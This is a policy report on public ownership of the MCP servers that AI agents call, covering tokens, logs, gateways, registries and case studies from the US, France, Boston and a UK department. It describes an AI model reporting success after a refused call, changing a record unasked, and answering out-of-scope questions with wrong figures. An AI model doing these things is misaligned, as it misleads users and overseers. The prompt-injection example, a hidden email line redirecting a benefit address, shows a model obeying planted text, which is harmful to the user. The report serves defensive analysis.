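# Public ownership of the tools AI agents call, as a means of controlling what agents do

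## How an agent reaches a government system

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a tax record, an inbox or a bank balance. Governments hold many of the records that people will want agents to read and correct, but private companies build nearly all the models. A state body that runs the tools might therefore gain some control over agents that it lacks over the models. It could set rules for what agents may do with the tools, record their actions and refuse some requests, whichever company built the model.

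Most tools for agents now share one format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta have since adopted it, according to Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a pilot study from the US General Services Administration. An MCP server is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls it accepts. The client is the application around the model, for instance a chat app, which connects to servers and passes calls and results back and forth. (MCP's own documents split this application into a "host" and its connectors, one per server. "Client" here covers both.)

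A model with a tendency to do harm can mislead the person reading its text, but it can delete a file only if it has a tool that deletes files. Stein (2026) makes this argument for looking at tools in *How are AI agents used?*, based on a survey of 177,436 public MCP tools conducted for the UK AI Security Institute. Tools that change things, rather than read or analyse them, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone went on to call the tool, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

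### One address change, from request to reply

Suppose a woman who receives housing benefit has moved. She tells an assistant app that she now lives at 14 Mill Lane and asks it to update her benefit record. The benefits agency is the tool owner, meaning that it runs an MCP server and sets the server's rules. The company that supplies both the app and the model is the vendor. The woman and the agency are invented, but the technical details follow the MCP version published on 28 July 2026.

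To learn what the agency offers, the client sends the server a `tools/list` message, and the server returns a catalogue of tools. Under the *Tools* chapter of the official Model Context Protocol specification (2026), each entry has a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that formally defines the tool's inputs. The agency's catalogue might include `view_claim`, which takes a claim number, and `change_address`, which takes a claim number, a new address and a moving date. The agency writes the catalogue, and its most basic decision about control is which tools to include. It has written no tool that deletes a claim, so no agent can delete one through this server. A server may also show each caller only the tools that the caller's credentials allow.

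The client then gives the catalogue and the conversation to the model, which chooses a tool. The model infers the link between the word "moved" and `change_address` from the tool's description; nobody has programmed it. The model outputs structured text containing the tool's name and inputs, and the client converts this into a request that a server can read. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) treats this division of labour as a buffer between an unpredictable model and a predictable protocol. All of this happens in software that the vendor supplies, and the vendor can alter the model's instructions, hide tools from it or train it to decline. The agency has so far seen only a request for its catalogue, so it cannot yet know whether the model has copied the claim number from an old letter about her mother's benefit.

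Before sending a call, the client can ask the user to approve it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that the client show the inputs first. This gives the woman a chance to spot the wrong claim number. In the research that Gaire and colleagues survey, human approval of this kind is the main defence against harmful agent actions, and often the only one. But approval is a setting in the client, which the agency does not run. Stein notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that skips permission prompts. The agency cannot tell from an incoming call whether she read the prompt, clicked through it or never saw one.

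On its first visit the client also lacks a credential. The server rejects its request with a 401 error code and directs it to an authorization server, which issues credentials. As *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains, the client then opens a browser, where the woman logs in to the authorization server and approves a specific request, such as permission to view and edit her claim. The client receives an access token, a string of characters that represents her approval, but never receives her password. Dissanayaka, who designs identity software at WSO2, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. The agency may run both servers or leave the authorization server to a separate body, such as a national login service.

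Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client must attach a token to every request, and the server must reject any token meant for a different server, so a token for the tax office does not work at the benefits agency. Authorization is optional, however. A server for public weather data can reasonably omit it, but a benefits server without it could not identify whose agent was calling.

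The client now sends `tools/call` with the tool's name, the inputs and the token, giving the agency its first chance to judge the request. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Here, the server must check that the token is genuine and current, that it covers changing an address as well as viewing one, and that the claim belongs to the person who gave approval. The agency can add its own rules. It might check that 14 Mill Lane exists, or hold any second change of address within a month. The ownership check catches the mother's claim number, regardless of how the model interpreted it. But if the woman also manages her mother's benefit and her token covers both claims, the request passes every check and the server changes the wrong record.

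The server has three possible replies:

- It can carry out the call.
- It can refuse. If the token is too narrow, the server should return error 403 with the name of the missing permission, and the client may go back to the woman for wider approval. If an input is faulty, the server returns a plain-language error, which the client should pass to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is handy for a mistyped date. It also gives a confused or hostile agent a hint about what to try next, which is one reason to limit the rate of calls.
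- It can pause and ask. The server returns an "input required" result with a question for the user, and the client sends the call again with the answer. In the example that the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give, a server asks for confirmation before it deletes three files.

The client collects the answer during the pause, so it could supply a "yes" that nobody gave. An agency that wants better evidence can ask the woman to confirm outside the client, for example on the agency's own website. The Model Context Protocol (2026) change log for the July revision provides for this, and the client gets the result by sending the original request again.

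If the checks pass, the server writes the new address to the benefits database using its own credential, because the rules forbid it to pass along the woman's token. From this point on, as Mendoza and colleagues observe of their own servers, the system works like a normal call to an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. The server returns the result to the client, which passes it to the model, and the model tells the woman that her address is now 14 Mill Lane. She sees only the model's message, not the agency's record, so if the server had refused the change and the model had reported success anyway, she might find out only when her letters went to the old flat. The agency also loses control of information once the server returns it. If `view_claim` returns her income, the vendor's software has it, and no check on the server can remove it.

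### What the agency cannot see

The server receives the call and its credentials, but not the model's reasoning or the rest of the conversation. This follows a design principle of the Model Context Protocol, that servers should receive only the context they need while the full history stays with the client. Servers also don't receive one another's exchanges with the client. *MCP Architecture*, a community guide from modelcontextprotocol.info, gives the example of an editor connected to a calculator and a document search. When the user asks for a sum, the document server receives neither the numbers nor the answer.

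People have good reason to want their conversations kept from the benefits agency. The woman may have discussed her health or her debts with the assistant in the same sitting, and the agency has no business reading that. But without the conversation, the agency can't tell very different events apart. She may have asked for the change, she may have asked only what would happen to her benefit if she moved and the model changed her address anyway, or a stranger may have her phone. In each case, the agency receives a `change_address` call with a valid token and a real address.

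The server also cannot verify what software is calling it. A client may state its name and version with each request, but the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that these labels are unverified and that servers should not base security decisions on them. The authorization server receives somewhat more information, because a client must identify itself there before it can obtain a token. In the newer method, the client provides a web address that leads to a description of the software. Dissanayaka cautions that this identifies a client without authenticating any particular agent. It does not identify the model either, and a vendor could replace the model behind the same app overnight. The agency therefore cannot enforce, from the call alone, a rule that only models with a good safety record may change addresses, though it can enforce a rule that nobody changes an address twice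 in a month.

### Permission, log and refusal point

A permission is a rule stating which caller may use which tool on which data, and for how long. The woman's might let the app use `view_claim` and `change_address` on her own claim for one hour. MCP expresses permissions as "scopes" attached to the token, and it encourages clients to begin with narrow scopes and request more only when a task needs them. She consents once, when she grants the token, but the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways she never pictured. A valid grant proves that she gave permission, but as Dissanayaka notes, it doesn't show that the agent should have wanted to use it.

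A log records the calls made to a server and what the server did with them. The US National Security Agency's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends recording the exact inputs of every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that reveals any later alteration. The agency's log entry for the address change would include the time, the tool, the claim, both addresses and whose token the client used. It would not include why the model made the call, because that part of the record is held on the client side. MCP has a standard way to attach a shared trace number to both records, but the vendor still has to keep its record and hand it over.

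A log doesn't stop anything by itself, but the agency can use it to restore the old address and to find patterns that no single call shows, such as 400 claims being moved to the same flat in one night. The NSA warns that many existing servers record very little. This is one of several weaknesses in MCP as people have built it so far.

A refusal point is a place where someone can block a call, delay it or send it to a person before it takes effect. The address change passes through several, run by different parties with different amounts of information on which to base a decision.

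| Refusal point | Who runs it | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Vendor | The whole conversation |
| The client asks the user | Vendor writes it, user answers | The conversation and the proposed call |
| The authorization server withholds a token | Agency or a separate login service | The user's login, the client's identity, the permissions it wants |
| The server rejects or pauses the call | Agency | The call, the token and the agency's own records |

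The vendor owns the points where it is easiest to tell what the woman wanted. At the points the agency owns, it can learn a lot about her claim but little about her wishes. The agency's refusals also bind only the agents that come through its server. An agent that logs in to the agency's public website through a browser is subject to whatever checks the website has.

### What a state could own

Besides the server, a state might take over a gateway, a program that stands in front of many servers so that every call to them passes through it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes one that intercepts each call, applies rate limits and approval rules, scans the responses for threats, and denies the call if any part of the gateway fails. Since July 2026, clients that call a remote server have had to put the tool's name in a message header, and servers must reject a message whose header and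 body don't match. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, this lets a gateway sort or limit calls by tool without reading the message body.

A government gateway could detect that one token holder had changed addresses at three agencies within a minute, a pattern none of the three would see alone. It could also halt every `change_address` call in the country at once. It could not check whether a particular claim belonged to a particular caller without a copy of the agency's records. It would also collect a record of each citizen's dealings with the state in one place, and a fault in it would cut off every agency behind it.

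A registry is a list of approved servers or callers that others consult before connecting. Mendoza and colleagues propose one for the US federal government, in which each agency keeps its own list and a central registry combines them. The registry lists the available servers and how to connect to them, but does not host or run them. Its managers can require accuracy tests and a security review before listing a server. A listing therefore gives some assurance that the woman's app has found the real benefits agency and not an imitation. But a client that already has a server's address can connect without consulting the registry, so a registry constrains clients only where their makers agree to use it or the law requires them to.

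The remaining candidate is the protocol, which is the furthest from any actual decision about a call. Whoever controls it sets the format of a call, including whether there is a field for a token and a way to refuse. A state that controlled MCP could in principle add a field for a verified model identity, which the benefits agency now lacks, but it could not use that control to block even one address change. The protocol's documentation, quoted by the NSA, states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so enforcement falls to whoever builds the clients and servers. MCP currently changes through written proposals that working groups review, so a government that wants a new field has to propose it and persuade the reviewers.

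### Owning, requiring and certifying

Public ownership means a state body runs the server or exchange itself. Short of that, a state can require others to run one, for example through a law that obliges private pension funds to offer agents a `change_address` tool with set permissions and logs. It can also certify servers run by others, by testing them and vouching for those that pass.

Ownership, requirements and certification differ in who decides about a single call. If the benefits agency owns the server, its staff write the check that stops the mother's claim number, can tighten it the same day, and hold the log. Under a requirement, the pension fund applies the check and keeps the log, and the regulator learns of a failure from a report, an inspection or a complaint, after the money has been misdirected. Certification is looser still, because the operator can change a server the day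 after it is tested. Mendoza and colleagues argue that agencies should own the servers for federal data because outsiders lack the expertise to represent the data correctly. They leave open who should certify servers and who decides which ones to trust.

Governments can also take the weaker step of only monitoring the tools agents use. Stein's method was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities that used public download figures to track the spread of tools that let agents move money. Such monitoring can warn a regulator that a risk is growing, but it doesn't give anyone a way to refuse a payment.

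### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction. It works because a model takes in its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which words have authority. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and tool outputs among the places it can appear. Suppose the woman asks her assistant to take the new address from her landlord's email, and the email contains a line in white text telling any AI system to give a different address. The model follows that line, the client sends the call with her valid token, and her benefits money goes to the wrong address. The injected text can also be in the agency's own records. If `view_claim` returns a free-text notes field and someone has written an instruction into it, the agency's server delivers that instruction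 to the model. The NSA therefore advises treating every output as untrusted input to whatever receives it, even if it comes from a component that has passed review.

An agent's change to someone's address may go well only because the model understood the request, nobody had tampered with what it read, and the vendor's app asked the user before acting. A public owner of the tool can't rely on any of these conditions. Existing systems use different safeguards instead, and each system should be judged by which of its permissions, logs and refusals still work when the model is mistaken, when someone has manipulated it, or when the user switches to another company's model.

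## Official servers for open data in the United States, France and Boston

Governments have mostly started with public data. The US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs across federal agencies, conducted the most detailed trial. In the summer of 2025, five of its fellows (Mendoza and colleagues) built MCP servers for two public datasets and measured how well an AI model answered questions with and without them. The Corps published the results in May 2026.

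### Two datasets, three rounds of tests

The fellows wanted one simple dataset and one difficult one. PLACES, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimates how common certain illnesses and habits are in each US county, town and census tract. Its flat tables are hosted on Socrata, a platform that many public bodies use for open data. USAspending, which the Treasury maintains, covers federal contracts, grants and loans. Its data come from more than 400 government sources, and its API has over a hundred endpoints, each for one kind of request.

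The fellows wrote 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending. The staff who run USAspending helped with the second set. Some questions required a specific number, such as how much the federal health department awarded to non-profits in Texas in fiscal year 2022 ($3.2 billion). Others were about how an agency produces its figures, or required a comparison between places or years. The fellows graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or missing.

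In the baseline round, on 24 July 2025, the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1) and Gemini (running 2.5 Flash) each received every question ten times, with no server. Both models explained methods well. On PLACES, ChatGPT got 93% of the methodology questions right and Gemini 88%, and on USAspending neither made a mistake. They did badly on questions that asked for figures. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong figure in 73% of these trials, and Gemini gave none in 63%. Much of the trouble came from dates. The CDC publishes PLACES about two years after it collects the underlying survey data, so the 2024 release describes 2022, but the models kept looking for 2022 figures in the 2022 release. With USAspending, they tended to tell the user how to look up the number instead of giving it.

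The fellows next tested whether better prompts would help, giving ChatGPT six of the number questions for each dataset in seven versions. Asking for citations or naming the dataset made little difference. When they asked ChatGPT to write the API request, it produced a valid one only 17% of the time. But when they pasted in the response that the API would have returned, in the last version, ChatGPT reliably picked out the right figure.

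For the final round, on 1 August, the fellows built the two servers and switched to Claude Sonnet 4, which they said was the only model that supported MCP at the time. They wrote ten new questions for PLACES. The USAspending server covered only some of the API's endpoints, so they split the old panel into 19 questions that the server's tools could answer and three that the tools could not. They then ran Claude with and without the servers.

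Claude answered all ten PLACES questions correctly with a server, but without one it attempted none and only gave directions to the dataset. On USAspending, it failed 15 of the 22 questions without the server. With the server, it correctly answered 17 of the 19 questions within the server's scope (89.5%), got one partially right, and missed one because a USAspending endpoint was down that day.

### The rise from 18% to 95%

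The study's summary reports that the servers raised accuracy from 18% to 95% but does not explain how either number was calculated. The 95% matches a simple average of the two scores with the servers, 100% and 89.5%. The 18% fits the same method if the seven USAspending questions that Claude got right without help were all among the 19. Claude would then have scored 37% on USAspending, and averaging that with zero for PLACES gives 18%. If the figures were calculated this way, they compare the same model with and without the servers, which is the fair comparison.

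Other comparisons in the study with the 95% figure are less fair, because the model, the interface and some of the questions all differ. The study's summary puts ChatGPT and Gemini at 2.1% on PLACES and 0% on USAspending for questions about numbers, while its introduction gives 5% for ChatGPT and 0% for Gemini. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues (2026) write in the release notice, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data*, that accuracy improved "by 95%", but a rise from 18% to 95% is 77 percentage points, or a little over fivefold.

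Even the fair comparison used only 29 questions and one model, and the people who built the servers also graded the answers. They describe the grading as manual and laborious, and admit that whether an answer is correct can be a matter of judgement. One question asked which states had the largest yearly increase in disaster spending, and they wrote in the answer key that there is no easy way to answer it.

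The models are also old now. The fellows tried an agent that could operate a web browser. On a USAspending question, it spent more than 16 minutes, applied the wrong filters and returned a wrong answer, while the server gave the right one in about a minute. Agents have become much better at using websites since then, so the gap is probably smaller, though a direct request to the API should still be quicker and cheaper. The Commerce Department may produce better measurements. According to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*, its acting chief data officer, Dominique Duval-Diop, said in early 2026 that the department was working with the National Science Foundation on a way to measure how accurately models answer questions about federal data.

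### Fewer refusals, including where the model should have refused

The servers also led the model to answer more questions. In preliminary trials without them, ChatGPT declined 22% of the questions that asked for data and Gemini declined 80%. Claude, with the servers connected, declined 3.4%. Some of the drop could reflect which model the fellows used, since ChatGPT and Gemini already differed widely without a server. But Claude's results on PLACES also suggest that the servers helped, because it went from answering none of the questions to answering all of them.

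On PLACES that was an improvement, because the answers were right. The results on the three USAspending questions outside the server's scope are more worrying. One was how much the Department of Education had committed in direct payments to individuals in fiscal year 2020, and the fellows had built no tool for that. Accuracy on these questions did not improve, and in some cases where the model had previously given no answer, it now used an unsuitable tool and returned a wrong number. Three questions are too few to estimate a rate. The 3.4% refusal figure may also exclude them, since it equals one in 29, and 29 is the number of questions the servers could answer. If so, it omits the questions Claude should have refused to answer.

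A tool's owner clearly has a lot of influence over the facts a model reports. Through the server, the fellows could steer Claude to the right year and make it distinguish a raw rate from one adjusted for age. They also changed its behaviour in a way they had not intended, because a model with a set of plausible tools is apparently more likely to use one than to report that none fits.

To address this, Mendoza and colleagues suggest that agencies add guardrails to the client, so that the model points users to documentation when it cannot answer. That is difficult for a public owner because vendors write most clients. An agency could instead have its server return a message saying that its tools do not cover the question. That helps only if the model makes a call the server can recognise as out of scope and then passes the message on to the user. The fellows list several such measures and describe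 them as ideas that still need research.

Claude Desktop, the vendor's client used in the final round, also seemed to cap the result of a tool call at about one megabyte, so the fellows advise agencies to send data in pages or begin with a summary.

The pilot also included no independent vendor or ordinary user. The fellows chose the client, installed the servers on a desktop computer and began their questions with "According to the CDC PLACES dataset" or "According to USAspending". Someone at home would just ask how many adults in the county have asthma, and the pilot does not show whether an assistant would then use the official server or take a number from a news article. In the test without the server, Claude correctly described a decade of trends in federal spending by combining other sources, including the Congressional Budget Office and private research groups, so USAspending's owners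 played no part in the answer.

### The argument for federal ownership

Some data owners object that they never designed their data for language models and that building a server would encourage misuse. Mendoza and colleagues share this worry but think it is too late for data owners to avoid language models. ChatGPT sent 12 million visits to federal websites in August 2025, and people can easily mistake a link to the CDC for proof that the number beside it came from the CDC.

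The fellows also found several unofficial servers for Census data and one for USAspending, all built by outsiders. Their main argument for official servers is that the people who maintain a dataset know things about it that are poorly documented, such as the two-year lag in PLACES. API documentation on a third-party site mentions that the 2023 release uses 2021 survey data for 29 measures, but doesn't explain that every release has this lag. The CDC's own methodology page and list of common questions don't mention it. Margins of error are another example. Cameron County's diabetes estimate is slightly higher than Brooks County's, but the margins are too wide to call it a real difference. A server that returned only the two estimates could lead the model to report that Cameron has more diabetes.

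They therefore want the staff who manage the data and the API to design each server, and to publish its code so that outsiders can inspect it and suggest fixes. Their own experience partly supports this. Partway through building the USAspending server, they realised that they should have grouped related requests as the website does, which the API's developers would have known from the start. But they did not test any unofficial server on their questions, so they have not shown by measurement that official ones are more accurate. They were not part of the USAspending team, yet with that team's advice they got 17 of 19 questions right. That suggests expert advice matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the experts must own the server.

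The line between official and unofficial servers is blurred. BetaNYC's *New Amsterdam's Open Government History* (2026) describes servers for New York City data that come from a civic group. One searches the city's official notices and another covers $129 billion of annual city spending. Liip's *City of Zurich's 900 open data sets now have an MCP server* describes a server that a Zurich city employee wrote for the city's 900 or so open datasets. Liip, a web company, then hosted it on its own machines so that people could use it without installing anything. Liip can therefore block a call or keep a log, so the hosted server is not publicly owned in the sense used here, even though a city employee wrote the code.

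Luxembourg has both official and independent servers. The national data portal, data.public.lu, announced its own experimental server in March 2026. It also lists an independent server, under the title *Luxembourg MCP*, with 21 tools covering subjects from legislation to live traffic. Residents who find the two side by side may not realise that the state is responsible for only one.

### A registry of registries

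The federal registry that Mendoza and colleagues propose would let an AI company search all the agencies' lists with a single query. They chose this "registry of registries" over one central list because a single office approving and managing everything could become a bottleneck.

Besides accuracy tests and a security review, the registry could require a server's makers to publish their test results and agree on a procedure for handling reports of flaws. The fellows suggest two possible hosts: Data.gov, the federal catalogue of datasets, or the office in the government's cybersecurity agency that manages .gov web addresses. The government would have to pay for hosting, for a data team to build and test each server, and for a central group to approve new entries.

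The registry's influence would come mainly from convenience. When the fellows wrote, a person who wanted to use a government server often had to find its code online, run it on their own computer and edit a settings file to connect it to their AI app. Few people will do that. If an app could find servers through the registry and connect by itself, most users would probably use listed servers by default, which would give server makers a reason to submit to the tests. But the tests would happen before listing, so they would not catch a model that uses a good server badly, as Claude did with the three questions outside the server's scope.

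GSA hosted the closest existing example, a public collection of servers for open government data. In February 2026 FedScoop reported that it had one entry, from the Census Bureau. Luke Keller, the bureau's chief innovation officer, advised data owners to take MCP seriously but called it "one of many answers".

### GovInfo, data.gouv.fr and Boston compared

Three public bodies have gone beyond a pilot. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) runs GovInfo, an archive of official federal documents. France runs data.gouv.fr, its national open data portal. Boston's technology department built a server for the city's open data.

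| | GovInfo | data.gouv.fr | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents can reach | Congressional documents, statutes, the Federal Register | Datasets on the national portal, plus descriptions of outside APIs | City data such as building permits, school locations and pothole reports |
| Can agents change anything? | No, search and retrieval only | No, ten read-only tools | No, read-only |
| How callers identify themselves | The API behind the server uses a free key | No key or login | Not stated in StateScoop's account |
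| What the owner logs | Not stated in GPO's announcement | Application log, optional error monitoring | Not stated in StateScoop's account |
| Status | Public preview (July 2026) | Open to everyone | Public access planned |

GPO announced its server on 22 January 2026, and its *Developer Hub* still described the server as a public preview in July. According to GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, the server gives the same response to any model that makes the same request. This is a sensible rule for a public archive, and it lets users switch from one company's model to another and get the same documents. It also means that GPO does not use the server to treat a careful model differently from a careless one.

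Callers need a key to use the GovInfo API behind the server, and anyone can get one free from api.data.gov, a shared government service. Such a key lets an API's owner count requests and cut off a caller who makes too many, but it does not reliably identify the person asking. Pipeworx, a private gateway that connects agents to more than 1,800 data sources, offers its own unofficial GovInfo server, which can use Pipeworx's key instead of the user's. GPO then receives requests from many people under one key, and it could not block one of them without blocking the rest unless Pipeworx helped.

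Another developer built an unofficial GovInfo server because the official one did not offer enough. Glama's *GovInfo API MCP Server* explains that the developer wanted access to every endpoint of the API for deep research. An owner's choice of tools is a strong control on agents when its server is the only way to reach the system. A benefits agency, for example, could then keep agents from deleting claims by not writing a tool for that. But GPO's API is open to the public, so anyone can build a server with more tools than the official one.

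France's server is the most open of the three. Anyone can connect to it at a public address "with no access restrictions", and the instructions in data.gouv.fr's *datagouv-mcp* cover 16 clients, including ChatGPT, Claude and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. The government's catalogue of public code lists the server as official (code.gouv.fr's *datagouv-mcp*), and the portal includes it in its user guide (data.gouv.fr's *Intelligence artificielle*). It needs no key because its tools are read-only "for now", according to the documentation. Operators can choose how much detail the application log records and can turn on a service that reports errors and slow responses. These settings help engineers keep the server running, but without a login the logs could not show which citizen an agent was acting for.

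The French tools also direct agents to sources outside the server. One tool returns up to 200 rows of a table at a time, and for large datasets the instructions suggest that the agent get the address of the raw file and download it directly. Other tools help the agent find an outside API, read its technical description and call it without going through the server. This is a good way to spread public data, but data.gouv.fr cannot observe these direct downloads and calls through its server, and a rule it placed on the server would not apply to them.

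Boston has the most ambitious plans for control. The Burnes Center at Northeastern University, which worked on the server with the city, warns that agents could book up scarce public services, file fraudulent requests or swamp government systems with traffic. Agents now mostly scrape web pages and guess how city systems work, and Boston wants to put a governed layer between them and those systems. Santiago Garces, the city's chief information officer, said in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Agentic AI Comes to City Hall* that a dependable server would make him more comfortable limiting the access that less secure tools have to city resources.

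The server Boston has built so far is more modest. MCP Market's *Boston Core* describes it as read-only access to the city's open data portal. Boston launched it in October 2025, and StateScoop's *Boston’s CIO wants the public — and other city governments — to use his* reported some months later that Garces still planned to open it to the public. The city tests whether Claude retrieves accurate and complete data, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civic Analytics Skills for Claude*.

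Garces has also tried to influence what the model does with the data. He drew on handbooks for policy analysts to write a set of "skills", step-by-step instructions that Claude follows when it analyses a city problem. One skill specifies which of the others to use and in what order. The skills can guide the model's reasoning, which a server cannot do. But they are only advice, because users choose whether to load them, and someone who wants a quick answer can leave them out.

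If Boston opens its server and tries to keep out less secure tools, it could not rely only on a client's description of itself, because MCP does not verify that description. The city would have to issue credentials to approved software and refuse all other clients. It would also have to deal with the open data portal, where anyone with a browser can get the same records.

### Why open data tests accuracy more than control

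A benefits agency must check that a claim belongs to the person whose agent is asking about it. The owner of PLACES has no comparable check to make, because nobody owns figures such as the 2022 rate of food insecurity in Wayne County, Michigan (19.4% of residents), and anyone may obtain them. The caller's identity therefore hardly matters, permissions have little to restrict, and the log records no changes that anyone might need to undo.

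Refusing requests doesn't achieve much either. An agent refused by GPO's server could get the same bill from the GovInfo website, the API, a bulk download or an unofficial server. Limiting how often each caller may use the service is still worthwhile, but it controls the server's load more than what agents do. An owner of open data mostly needs the model to pick the right tool, fill in the right year and report the result correctly, which is roughly what the pilot measured.

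Mendoza and colleagues recommend strict security review for internal systems that hold sensitive data, and argue that servers for public data do not face the same risks. This is mostly right, although a public dataset can contain injected instructions, and an agent that reads them may also have access to the user's email or bank account.

Federal staff have started experimenting with tools that would make control more important. Starting in September 2026, GSA invited government employees at every level to build prototype servers for its *Model Context Protocol Server and AI Agent Government Hackathon*. Teams could let agents query a dataset, retrieve information from a government service or submit information to one. In the demonstration videos, a chatbot retrieves records of Medicare and Medicaid enrollees and files a disability claim with the Department of Veterans Affairs.

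The rules allow teams to use only data that are already public. Teams must use a sandbox, a copy cut off from the live service, to test any tool that submits information, and GSA will not deploy the results publicly. Entries were due on 23 November. Judges score them on technical quality, innovation, fit with the agency's mission and presentation. Teams must also describe their security considerations, but none of the four criteria covers stopping a claim that the veteran never asked to file.

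## A UK trade department's server for confidential records

Unlike the owners of open data, the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had to control who could see which record when it connected an AI assistant to Data Hub, the system that holds its dealings with companies. Two of its staff, Mills and Chernbumroong (2026), in *Using single sign-on and MCP to safely connect AI to live government data*, described the work in May 2026. (In July the government renamed the department the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.)

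### What the department built

Officials enter notes in Data Hub after meetings or correspondence with business contacts. These notes can run to many pages a day, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT Business Intelligence (BI) Subject Tagger*. Investment advisers used to search Data Hub by hand and paste what they found into DBT Assist, the department's AI tool. The Office for Investment asked for a direct connection, and the DBT Assist team built an MCP server. An adviser can now ask "What previous interactions has DBT had with Company X?" and get an answer with links to the original records.

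The server and DBT Assist use the same single sign-on, one login that works across many of the department's systems. The server runs in a virtual private cloud, a closed-off part of a cloud provider's network. This cloud has no access points from outside, so a stranger's agent cannot send the server a request.

Because the server is separate from DBT Assist, other AI applications in the department can use it too, if they support MCP, run where they can reach the private network and complete the sign-on. The department doesn't have to build a new link to Data Hub for each one, and any rule it writes into the server applies to every application that connects. Staff also have Microsoft Copilot, according to a minister's answer to Parliament in June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026). Mills and Chernbumroong do not report connecting Copilot to the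 server, but if the department did so, the same checks could apply to it, along with any mistakes in them.

Mills and Chernbumroong report less manual work and faster access to information, but they give no figures and publish no security test. They write that the team is "improving access controls to include more detailed permissions", but do not say what the current permissions are, which account the server uses to read Data Hub, or what it logs.

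Those details matter because many kinds of people can log in. The Department for Business and Trade's *Privacy Policy* lists staff, trade advisers, local enterprise partners, the devolved administrations and contractors among the users of services such as Data Hub. Single sign-on identifies users but doesn't determine what each of them may read.

### Delegated access, step by step

The standard way to settle it is delegated access, in which a user lets software use some of her own rights, as the benefits claimant did with her assistant app. Suppose Ruth, an investment adviser, asks about Company X. The steps below follow the current MCP specification, but Ruth and the permission's name are invented, and DBT's set-up may differ.

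1. Ruth signs in, and the client asks the department's sign-on service for a token with a stated scope, say `interactions:read`, for use at the Data Hub server.
2. The sign-on service issues the token with an expiry time. It may grant fewer scopes than the client requested.
3. The client sends the token with each call, and the server checks it.
4. The server checks the record. Ruth's scope allows her to read notes of interactions in general, so the server still has to establish whether she may read this one.

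Developers can easily leave out the last step, because everything appears to work without it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying only on the scopes in a token, with no authorization logic on the server, as a common mistake.

The access token's expiry time also doesn't show how long the client's permission lasts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless, but doesn't specify a number of minutes. The sign-on service may issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ruth to log in again. The permission can therefore last for weeks even if each access token expires after ten minutes.

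Scopes only help if people keep them narrow. According to the *Official Technical Assessment* from Defra, the UK's environment department, users of a server for the code-hosting site GitHub tend to grant it full access to their repositories so that everything works. MCP's guidance is to start narrow, but if a server does not specify which scopes a call needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises.

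The Model Context Protocol project has released an extension that lets an employer's sign-on system, rather than individual staff, decide which servers each employee's client may reach. According to the project's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the client shows the sign-on system that Ruth has logged in, and the system checks her groups and roles. If the policy allows access, the system issues a grant that the client exchanges for an access token. Otherwise the client gets no token. Ruth doesn't see a consent screen for each server, and when she leaves, an administrator can cut off her access in one place. Tokens already issued may still work until they expire, unless the server checks with the issuer.

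The extension is optional and works only with clients that support it. It would also leave most of DBT's problem unsolved, because it determines whether Ruth can use the Data Hub server but not which companies' notes she can read there.

### One question, two correct answers

Suppose Data Hub holds three notes on Company X. The first records a meeting at a trade fair, the second records a visit to the company's factory, and the third contains a warning that the company may close that factory. The department restricts the third note to the small team handling the case. Ruth is on that team, but Owen, a contractor who organises export events, is not.

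Ruth and Owen type the same question into DBT Assist. Both are logged in and have valid tokens with the scope `interactions:read`. Ruth should get an answer based on three notes and Owen one based on two. Whether they do depends on how the server reaches Data Hub.

The server can access Data Hub with the user's rights or through a single account that is allowed to read everything. In the first case, the server obtains a second token, issued for Data Hub and representing Owen, and Data Hub applies the same restrictions as if he had searched by hand. In the second, every request reaches Data Hub from the same account, whoever made it, so the server has to reproduce the restrictions in its own code.

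| How the server reaches Data Hub | Notes behind Ruth's answer | Notes behind Owen's answer | Caller in Data Hub's own log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second token for each official | 3 | 2 | Ruth or Owen |
| One powerful account, with a record check in the server | 3 | 2 | The server |
| One powerful account, without a record check | 3 | 3 | The server |

In the last case, the links to sources would not protect the department. Data Hub could refuse to open the restricted note when Owen clicked its link, but he would already have read about the factory in the model's summary. Telling the model to leave out restricted notes would be a poor substitute for a check, since the note would already have left the server and Owen might get the model to reveal its contents. The server has to withhold the note from the model.

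The powerful account is popular because it is easy to set up. In November 2025, the blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) pointed out that the specification then gave servers no standard way to authenticate to the system behind them, while security guidance forbade them to forward the user's token. Developers instead used stored credentials, such as a service account token for Grafana's official server and a secret key for Stripe's. The current specification allows a server to obtain a separate token from the authorization server of the system behind it, but an older government database may not be able to issue one.

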